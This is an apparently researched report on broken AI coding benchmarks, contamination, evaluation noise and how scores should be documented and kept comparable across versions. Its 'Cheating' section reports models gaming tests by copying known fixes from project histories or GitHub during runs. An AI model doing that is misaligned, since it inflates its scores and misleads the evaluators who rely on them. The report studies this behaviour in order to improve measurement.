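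OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited tasks had *narrow* tests, which require details of one particular solution. One such task comes from pylint, which checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a function takes. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. If a patch solves the problem with a function of a different name, the tests crash before they check any diagrams.

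Another 18.8% had *wide* tests, which check for things the task didn't request. In an example from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

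These percentages are shares of the 138 audited tasks. They correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, a total of 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. Some readers mistook them for shares of the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

The reviewers had passed all 82 of these tasks in 2024. The flaws went unnoticed for so long partly because they matter little while models are weak. When GPT-4o scored 33.2%, it failed about 334 tasks, and the flawed tasks could account for at most a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and the same 82 could account for up to 86% of them.

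OpenAI also looked for contamination because its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the report did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

To test this more widely, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, interrogate three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the answers and could try new questions depending on the replies. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models recalled material from the benchmark:

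- GPT-5.2 completed a half-quoted task description and wrote out the exact fix.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of both the description and the fix.

These examples prove that some of the material was in the training data of all three companies' models. They don't show how much, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall.

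### The second audit: SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the public part of Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. It has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the tasks require longer code changes. Scale AI also added a list of requirements to each task to make up for vague reports. OpenAI said Pro wasn't perfect but had far less contamination, and no model had recited a complete fix.

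A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, begged readers the next day not to switch to that benchmark. Its author had used Claude to help audit 100 random tasks and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task required a wrong answer because the project had first programmed an "is not one of" check to do the opposite, and the benchmark had kept the tests from before the correction. Someone else audited the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

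OpenAI published its own audit on July 8. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's findings. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, of the 731 tasks, the agents and the researcher found 200 broken (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

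It sorted the flaws into four kinds, two of which are the February categories renamed. The examples below come from both benchmarks. The LessWrong post describes the NodeBB example, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the OpenLibrary example.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (earlier "narrow") | pylint: the tests need a function name that the task never gives | Too low |
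| Underspecified prompt (earlier "wide") | sympy: the task describes one problem and the tests check three | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | NodeBB, a web forum: users should be able to register without an email address, but every test supplies one | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | OpenLibrary, a book catalogue: the task asks for one space and the test wants two | Too low |

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

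### How can a score exceed the ceiling?

A benchmark's *noise ceiling* is the highest score a model could fairly reach, given that some tasks are broken. The simplest estimate assumes that nobody can pass a flawed task:

noise ceiling = 1 − (flawed tasks / all tasks).

| | Verified | Pro, agents and researcher | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 | 249 |
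| Noise ceiling | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Flawed tasks the best model must have passed | none | at least 56 | at least 105 |

In February, the leader on Verified was 19 points short of a perfect score but could fairly gain fewer than 3 of them. By June, according to Digital Applied (2026), a public leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, and developers had measured nearly all the scores on the list themselves. A score of 95% means passing 475 of the 500 tasks, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. On Pro, the best score was already well above both ceilings when OpenAI published its audit.

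Weak tests explain part of the excess. A low-coverage test doesn't stop anyone from passing, so it shouldn't lower the ceiling. The agents and researcher chose low coverage as the main flaw in 4.1% of all Pro tasks, and the engineers chose it in 9.4%. Leaving these tasks out raises the two ceilings to 76.7% and 75.3%, which nearly match. The best score then exceeds them by only 4 or 5 points.

Models can also guess what a strict test requires. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges read the description and tests of every task in Verified and Pro. They counted a task as too strict only if both judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail, which was the case for 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. On Verified, the top 30 submissions still passed 31% of these tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. One of the too-strict tasks is to fix a Django date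 field that crashes on huge numbers. The test accepts only the output "0-0-0", although the task description doesn't specify the output. A model with a good knowledge of Django has some chance of choosing the same output as the maintainers.

The judges seem fairly reliable. On tasks with known answers, they flagged 89% of those with strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests. The fair examples were clear cases, though, since at least 90% of the top submissions had solved them, so the judges may make more mistakes on ordinary tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. 61% of them now passed, which would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 points. Some of those patches may be wrong, because loosening tests also lets bad work through. When the researchers made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged,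 29% of the failed patches passed.

The last explanation is that the model has access to the fix, either because it memorized it in training or because it finds it during the test. A high score doesn't show which of these happened.

Errors in both directions can partly cancel out. Datacurve, the start-up behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had an AI judge review runs by ten model set-ups on 30 random Pro tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted bad work 8.5% of the time. If both figures are shares of all runs, as their sum of about a third suggests, scores were about 15 points too low on average. The error varied widely between models, because some gain more than others from the lenient tests.

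### Telling the causes apart

The term "broken benchmark" covers at least five problems, which call for different remedies.

*Broken graders* are the most straightforward problem, because people can find and repair them without knowing how a model was trained. Repairs may barely change a ranking, as with Terminal-Bench 2.0.

*Contamination* happens during training. A model can benefit without having memorised a fix, because it may have read the discussion of a bug, the project's later code or, as with `edit_only`, its release notes. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites research on two older sets of programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps between 32% and 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common exercises are also easier.

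Contamination does more damage when the graders are also broken. A capable model can solve a fair task without having memorized it, but on an unfair one, memorization may be the only reliable way to supply the missing detail. Suppose two equally capable models each solve 410 of Verified's 418 other tasks, but one has memorized enough to pass 50 of the flawed tasks and the other only 10. They score 92% and 84%, and the whole gap comes from memorization. OpenAI made this argument for retiring the benchmark, and it is a stronger reason than the number of flawed tasks alone.

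Nobody can remove contamination from a finished model, and developers can't easily keep public code out of the next one. New tasks help for a while, which is why ExpertCrowd-SWE's engineers invented theirs. Developers also screen for contamination. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-bench scores but still report them.

*Training towards the test* can distort results even if no task has leaked. A developer can have a model practise on thousands of other GitHub bugs with the same kind of hidden tests as the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that collections of training tasks for coding agents use the same format as the benchmarks. This practice teaches a model to fix bugs, but it may also teach habits that only help with this kind of grading, such as guessing the names that maintainers like to use.

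One possible sign is a sharp drop on a test with a different design. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, whose tasks do not come from existing fixes. But a DeepSWE solution needs about 5.5 times as much new code, so the tasks may have been too hard for the model. OpenAI's audits did not try to measure this effect, and it's the least well documented of the five.

*Cheating* happens while the test is running. Pro's test environment contained each project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. In Datacurve's sample, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up that change and copied it in more than 12% of runs. These runs made up a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. The sample is small, at roughly 90 runs per model, but others saw the same behaviour. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center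 for AI Safety, describes similar lookups in project histories and on the internet. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026 because models were copying fixes from project histories.

A model that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task itself. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the 731-task benchmark.

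Unlike contamination, cheating leaves traces in the record of what the agent did, so testers can look for it and take away the points. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now counts an attempt as a failure if the agent obtained the answer from elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its points. Testers now have to secure the test environment against the model they are testing.

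Even a benchmark with no faults can reach *saturation*. Broken graders make saturation easy to misjudge, because scores may level off well below 100%. Verified looked nearly saturated at about 80% in February, when faults in the benchmark may have caused most of the remaining failures.

### Was OpenAI discrediting a test it was losing?

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it had something to gain from both announcements. In February, The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated test can flatter rivals, especially those with open models. The suspicion was stronger in July, when an article on the Chinese news site Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), accused OpenAI of a double standard for rejecting the benchmark just after being overtaken by xAI's Grok 4.5. It quoted internet users who said that OpenAI was changing the exam because it couldn't bear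 to lose. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the July announcement coincided with the release of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer that trails on a popular test loses less by abandoning it than one that leads, and OpenAI was behind on Pro. The 80.3% was Claude Fable 5's score, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to figures from Anthropic's June launch that the website Wombatech reproduces. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points. That put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and a point behind Claude Code with Fable 5.

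OpenAI's claims are also hard to check because, as Ganhotra points out, it published its conclusions from both audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't dispute individual verdicts on the 82 or the 249 tasks. By contrast, anyone can download the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 review.

Still, people with other interests found the same flaws. The LessWrong audit came out more than four months before OpenAI's. Datacurve had a product to promote, but Aggarwal and Hu, who work at Purdue University, flagged a slightly larger share of Pro than OpenAI's engineers did. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which required reliable tests for a different purpose, kept only 461 of Pro's 731 tasks after an AI model checked their quality.

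Scale AI does not seem to have published a rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is a revised benchmark that Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, released in October. They hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours judging the suspicious tasks. A second engineer then tested each corrected instruction by solving the task from the text alone. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original 731.

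That is about twice the share that OpenAI called broken, but in just over half of the 480, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment. It is fairer to compare only the tasks whose tests demanded something unstated or contradicted the instructions. Dan and colleagues count 156 of these, or 21%. OpenAI's two reviews give 23% and 25%, excluding the low-coverage tasks. The categories don't match exactly, but the benchmark's maker and its best-known critic roughly agree on how common the problem was.

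The repairs also show that these flaws made models fail. Dan and colleagues tracked 27 tasks with corrected instructions, including 18 that every system had failed before the corrections. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

On the repaired benchmark, with internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-6 Astra, solves 96.9%. The scores may still partly reflect memory, because the original fixes are older than the models. OpenAI's commercial interest may explain when it spoke up about the flaws, but the flaws were real, and removing them has not obviously helped the company.

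### What came after

The repaired Pro was saturated on the day it came out. Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks, and even a set of 51 hard tasks doesn't separate the top four systems. Dan and colleagues argue the benchmark is still useful, and for some purposes they are clearly right. Smaller and cheaper models score between 87% and 97%, so buyers can still use it to compare them. A company that changes its coding agent can also run the suite to check that nothing has stopped working, since every task is now known to be solvable.

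Testers have switched suites several times for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis used a version of Pro in its index in May 2026 and DeepSWE from June. In October it switched to FrontierCode, which grades a code change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, and in November to a harder version of FrontierCode.

DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch to avoid Pro's problems, but they still had some of them. *TestJack* (2026) judged that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, about a quarter, left out a requirement. It looked for requirements that the prompt didn't state and that most of the successful models had skipped, so these omissions did not necessarily lower any model's score.

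FrontierCode's new edition leaves more room for progress. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous edition. The benchmark's tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily audit them. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how coding agents are measured.

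## What must be written down for a score to be checked?

Auditors could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because anyone can download the tasks and their tests. To check a model's score, a reader also needs to know how the tester ran the model and what the model answered. The documentation needed to check a score has three layers.

| Layer | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Purpose, source of the tasks, known errors, licence |
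| Run | Model version, prompt, harness version, tools, computing allowed per task, number of attempts, grader, date |
| Result | Score, uncertainty, log of each answer |

### Describing the benchmark

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for describing a benchmark. Similar forms already existed for models and datasets, but facts about benchmarks were often missing or scattered across papers and code. A card covers the benchmark's basic details, purpose, data and scoring method, the risks it tests for, and legal and ethical matters such as the licence.

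The entries on limitations probably do the most to prevent misreading. BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias with 58,492 examples. Its card warns that it covers only certain kinds of bias and only US English, so a developer in India shouldn't take a good score as evidence about caste bias. RealToxicityPrompts tests whether models produce abusive text, and its card warns that the automatic detector used for grading can make mistakes.

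To test the form, Sokol and colleagues interviewed potential users and asked benchmark makers to check cards that software had drafted from their papers. Users found it easier to tell similar benchmarks apart, and the makers liked the cards. These reactions are encouraging, but they don't show that the cards help people choose better benchmarks.

The form also has no separate field for errors found after release, so these would have to go under "limitations". Someone updating the card for SWE-bench Verified could note that OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, but couldn't list them, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task.

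### One model, two honest scores

CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on this benchmark, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reproduce:

| Field | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Bench Hard |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
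| Scaffold | Claude Code | CORE-Agent |
| Total cost | $87 | $169 |
| Score | 77.8% | 42.2% |

If both reports gave only the benchmark, the model and the score, a reader might suspect an error or a lie. The reports also list the scaffolds, and the difference between them probably explains the gap. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, of which the model solved 35 with one scaffold and 19 with the other. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since it is nearly four standard errors.

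Readers can't correct for the scaffold by adding a fixed number of points. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Code scored 42.2% and CORE-Agent 51.1%. That difference is only four tasks and could be luck, but it is no evidence that Claude Code helps every model. The record should also include the grader, because the leaderboard's maintainers corrected some CORE-Bench grades by hand.

Even with the same scaffold, two testers can give a model different tests. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the discrepancy to how the two systems enforced limits on memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount for each task. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system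 let containers exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then tried six limits with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of them show the pattern:

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising them further let the agent use methods it couldn't have used before. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science software. Under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any code, whereas an agent that writes the maths itself can still succeed. A strict limit therefore favours agents that use few resources, and loosening it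 shifts the advantage to agents that make good use of resource-intensive tools.

Anthropic recommends stating two figures for each task: the resources the system guarantees and the level at which it shuts the container down. Until testers document and match these settings, it advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, chose limits that didn't affect the scores and gave agents eight hours for every task.

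### Smaller settings, and some hidden ones

Some differences in settings matter less. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Each used its own prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that entire 6-point range.

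The service that hosts the model can matter more, and testers have less control over it. Epoch AI found that some services cut answers short or returned empty ones. Amazon's service didn't receive the correct setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the "low", "medium" and "high" versions all performed the same. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Readers couldn't detect any of these problems from a record that lists only the model.

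The record should also include the number of tasks run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

Recording a score's date helps readers because testers change their methods. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and output limits for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which also gives the new set-up its own version number.

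### Why the result needs a log

A reader who doesn't know how many attempts a score is based on can't tell whether a 3-point improvement is real or due to luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. Even at a temperature of 0, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points.

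Logs of individual answers let readers regrade a doubtful answer or compare two models task by task. On its benchmarking website, Epoch AI publishes the prompt, answer and score for each question. Internally, it also links every result to the exact version of the code that produced it.

Batzner and colleagues used such logs to find out why scores differ. They reran three small models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM suite and compared their results with the official ones question by question. One benchmark asks whether two shop listings describe the same product. All 1,000 question numbers matched the official ones, but every question was different. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, had ordered the rows differently, so the same instructions with the same random seed selected different products.

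On a reasoning benchmark, one Pythia model's official answers were all blank and scored zero. The model had started each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop reading. In the rerun, the answers weren't blank and some earned points. No one could have learned from the final scores alone that the answers were blank or that line breaks were the reason. Even with the logs, Batzner and colleagues had to examine HELM's files and code to work out what had happened.

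### Every Eval Ever: a common record

Testers who document everything still store it in incompatible ways. Every Eval Ever, which a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, is both a standard file format and a public collection of results in that format. Each file has entries for:

- who produced the result, and whether they developed the model;
- the model, and the service or software that ran it;
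- settings such as temperature and maximum output length;
- the score and how to interpret it.

An optional second file holds the individual answers.

The entry on interpretation prevents some surprisingly basic mistakes. A score of 0.31 may be good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, and poor on a coding test. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, has a subtler problem. Its formula is

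perplexity = *e*^(*L* / *N*),

where *L* is the total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in words and others in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same error gives a perplexity of 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token. Someone who compared the two figures might conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

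Software converts logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect into the common format. Contributors can leave most fields blank, which lets the collection include old and poorly documented results. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so corrections go into a new record that links to the old one. The collection also keeps conflicting results. For instance, its rules allow both published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7% and 48.8%, because the two records list different harnesses.

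By May 2026 the collection held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 original formats. Most formats leave out the settings that a reader would need:

| Field | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's data or source | 96% |
| Name of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
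| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight. If every result counts equally instead, the service is missing or unknown in 98% of results. About 71% of the results come through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so the figures mainly describe what researchers put in their papers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* is therefore only partly fair in attributing the gaps to model providers.

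In the pooled results, five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems tested most often. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the prices of the models. They assume that every benchmark has 1,000 short questions, so the true cost would be much higher for agent tasks. Reusing old results could save much of this money, but only if the records are good enough for the new purpose.

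### Evaluation Cards: warnings for the reader

Few people who consult a benchmark score will open a data file to check it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website, released in June, that combines the records from Every Eval Ever with automatically written BenchmarkCards. To decide what the website should contain, the researchers reviewed 52 papers with 730 recommendations on evaluation and interviewed technical and policy staff (10 people according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text).

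The tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, or 101,955 by the main text's count. It gives readers four kinds of information, which the paper calls signals:

| Signal | Question | Finding in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record include the basic settings for a rerun? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field form does the benchmark's record fill in? | A median of 10.7% |
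| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the score? | Only one party had reported 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Do scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%? | 94 of 181 groups with reports from several organisations did |

Technical readers can see which fields are missing, and other readers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

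The settings most often missing were the maximum output length (absent from 95.6% of results) and the temperature (93.9%). For agent benchmarks, no record described how the harness ran the agent or what limits it imposed. Anthropic's experiment shows that such limits can change a score by several points. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

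According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the tool's website now covers 134,652 scores, up from 50,461 in the paper, and 78% of the scores on the website lack at least one setting. Output length is still the most common omission, at 77%. The improvement since the paper doesn't necessarily mean that testers have become more open, because a few large contributions with complete settings could have produced it.

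The median completeness in the June findings was 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. This low figure reflects how many cards the project had written more than how well benchmark makers document their work. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the others 11%.

The disagreements between scores are also hard to interpret. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, plausibly because they used different settings. A 41-point gap between two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro is more suspicious, because Meta released several sizes of Llama 3.2 and the two reports may concern different ones. In a sample that Reuel and colleagues checked by hand, the software that matches names across sources was right for 98.3% of models but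 only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some apparent disagreements could come from comparing scores on two different tests.

### What documentation costs

Temperature and maximum output length are among the easiest fields to report, yet they are also among those most often missing. A harness usually sends both with every request, so it can write them to a file automatically. A small team that uses one of the three supported harnesses can then convert the file with a short command. Some gaps are legitimate because some services don't let testers choose every setting, but testers can note this in the record.

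Other fields take more work to fill in. To report uncertainty between runs, a team has to repeat them, and five attempts at PaperBench would cost about $47,500, compared with $9,500 for one. Checking that a hosting service runs an open model correctly is also laborious, and Epoch AI says such problems slow down hobbyists and academics in particular. Requiring every field could discourage the independent testers readers most need, which is a good reason to accept partial records.

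Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that forms filled in by hand have rarely caught on. Competing forms make this worse. *EvalCards*, for example, is a separate proposal with a similar name that asks for its own set of disclosures. Testers are more likely to cooperate if they only have to enter a result once. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a record to a model's public page, with a link back to the full version.

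Publishing logs can also expose held-out tasks and their solutions. In Every Eval Ever, the file of individual answers includes each question and its correct answer, and the log of a successful agent contains a working solution. Once these are online, developers may collect them as training data, and agents with web access may find them during a test. Epoch AI notes that testers must keep updating their lists of blocked websites because other sites copy parts of benchmarks.

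A maintainer can limit the damage by publishing full logs only for the public tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE could do this for its 24 released tasks and give only settings and scores for the other 76. Outsiders would then have to trust the maintainer on most of the benchmark, unless an auditor could inspect the private logs.

*Hashes* could provide a small part of the missing evidence. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. Two testers could keep their questions private and compare only the hashes to confirm that they had used the same questions. Every Eval Ever already calculates a hash for each question and its answer, but its format requires the question to be in the same file, so testers would have to share the hashes separately.

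A complete form can also give a bad test undeserved credibility. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation, so their tool gives no grades or pass marks. Its reproducibility check covers only a few settings and ignores hardware, so two runs whose records pass it could still differ because of memory limits. The agent that scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing could have had a perfect record of its settings, attempts and answers. Anyone could then have reproduced the score, but it still would not have measured how well the agent handles customer service.

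## How can a suite change without breaking comparison over time?

Scores on a suite that never changes stay comparable, but they mean less each year as models train on its tasks, users discover broken graders and the best models approach a perfect score. Maintainers can fix these problems by changing the tasks, but then 60% on this year's version may take more or less ability than 60% on last year's.

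### Five ways to change

Maintainers have five main options, which they can combine.

| Method | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected re-release | SWE-bench Pro V2, with 391 repaired tasks | Comparison with scores from the faulty version |
| Dated snapshot | FrontierMath's private question set of 28 February 2025 | Quick repairs, since errors stay until the next snapshot |
| Rotating held-out tasks | LiveBench, which adds questions regularly and delays publishing the newest | Constant difficulty, and the money for a steady supply of tasks |
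| Regular rounds | MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software | Results between rounds, and continuity when a test changes |
| Harder successor | FrontierCode 2.0 | The old record, which stops growing |

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf in rounds. Everyone who enters a round follows the same version of the rules and meets the same deadline, and each result carries the round's version number. MLCommons can replace a test between rounds. In 2025 it replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B as the large language model that entrants train, so training times from before and after the change aren't comparable.

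Rotating questions causes a similar problem even when the format stays the same. AIME has new questions every year, so if one model scores 5 points higher on the 2026 questions than another did on the 2025 questions, the only reason may be that the 2026 questions were easier.

How much a correction disrupts comparison depends on what the maintainer changes. After fixing a grader, the maintainer can regrade saved answers, including those from models that developers have since withdrawn. Aggarwal and Hu did this with SWE-bench's failed patches. If the maintainer rewords a task, the saved answers can't be reused, and the maintainer has to run every model on the task again.

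Readers also need to know which version a score comes from. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists results under labels such as `FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private`, which give the date of the question set and show that it is private. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends printing the version next to the benchmark's name wherever it appears and giving each version a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers. For older results without a version, it suggests assuming that any model tested before a change took the earlier version. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with results from after the change, because some testers keep using old copies.

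When versions of a benchmark aren't clearly labeled, researchers have to infer changes from the scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses results that Artificial Analysis collected under several methods. It treats a benchmark as a new version if, between one saved copy of the results and the next, more than half of the models' scores change and the median change is at least one percentage point. This rule split 33 benchmarks into 40 separate tests.

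### Converting scores with anchor models

*Anchor models* are models that a maintainer runs on both the old and the new version of a suite, so that scores on one can be converted into scores on the other. Suppose three anchors have these scores:

| Anchor | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 60 |

A new model takes only the new version and scores 54, which is between B and C. In that range, 15 points on the new version correspond to 10 on the old one, so the converted score is

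70 + (10/15) × (54 − 45) = 76.

The result can be almost as precise as a direct measurement. If all the scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the 76 has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points, compared with 3.9 for a model that took the old version. But the 4.3-point margin assumes that the relationship between the versions is the same for the new model as for the anchors, and that assumption can fail in several ways.

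A single anchor isn't enough to convert scores between editions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on one edition of FrontierCode and 45.5% on the next. From that pair alone, a maintainer can't tell whether to convert new scores to the old scale by adding 9.1 points or multiplying by 1.2. A score of 20% on the new edition would become 29.1% by the first method and 24% by the second. More anchors show which method fits, but only within the range of scores they cover. In the worked example, extending the line beyond anchor C would convert a new score of 96 into an impossible 104.

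Converting scores between versions can fail when the new version tests different abilities. If the old version contains short bug fixes and the new one adds day-long projects, two models that both scored 70 on the old version might score 35 and 55 on the new one. No single conversion can be right for both. A maintainer can check for this problem by leaving out one anchor (a model scored on both versions), predicting its old score from the other anchors and comparing the prediction with the real score.

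If the old version is saturated, several anchor models may score about 95 on it but between 60 and 80 on the new one. Every new score in that range then converts to about 95, and the maintainer can report only that the model would have been near the top of the old scale.

Conversion also carries over errors in the old scores. If the anchor models trained on the old tasks, their old scores are too high, and the new model's converted score will be too high as well.

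### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Anchors link two versions. An *item response model* can link dozens of tests, even if no AI model has taken all of them. Psychologists developed it to compare students who sat different exams. The chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which controls how quickly success becomes more likely as ability rises. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With *a* set to 1, this is the simple model of ability and difficulty in NIST's report on statistical methods.

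The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so P becomes the expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

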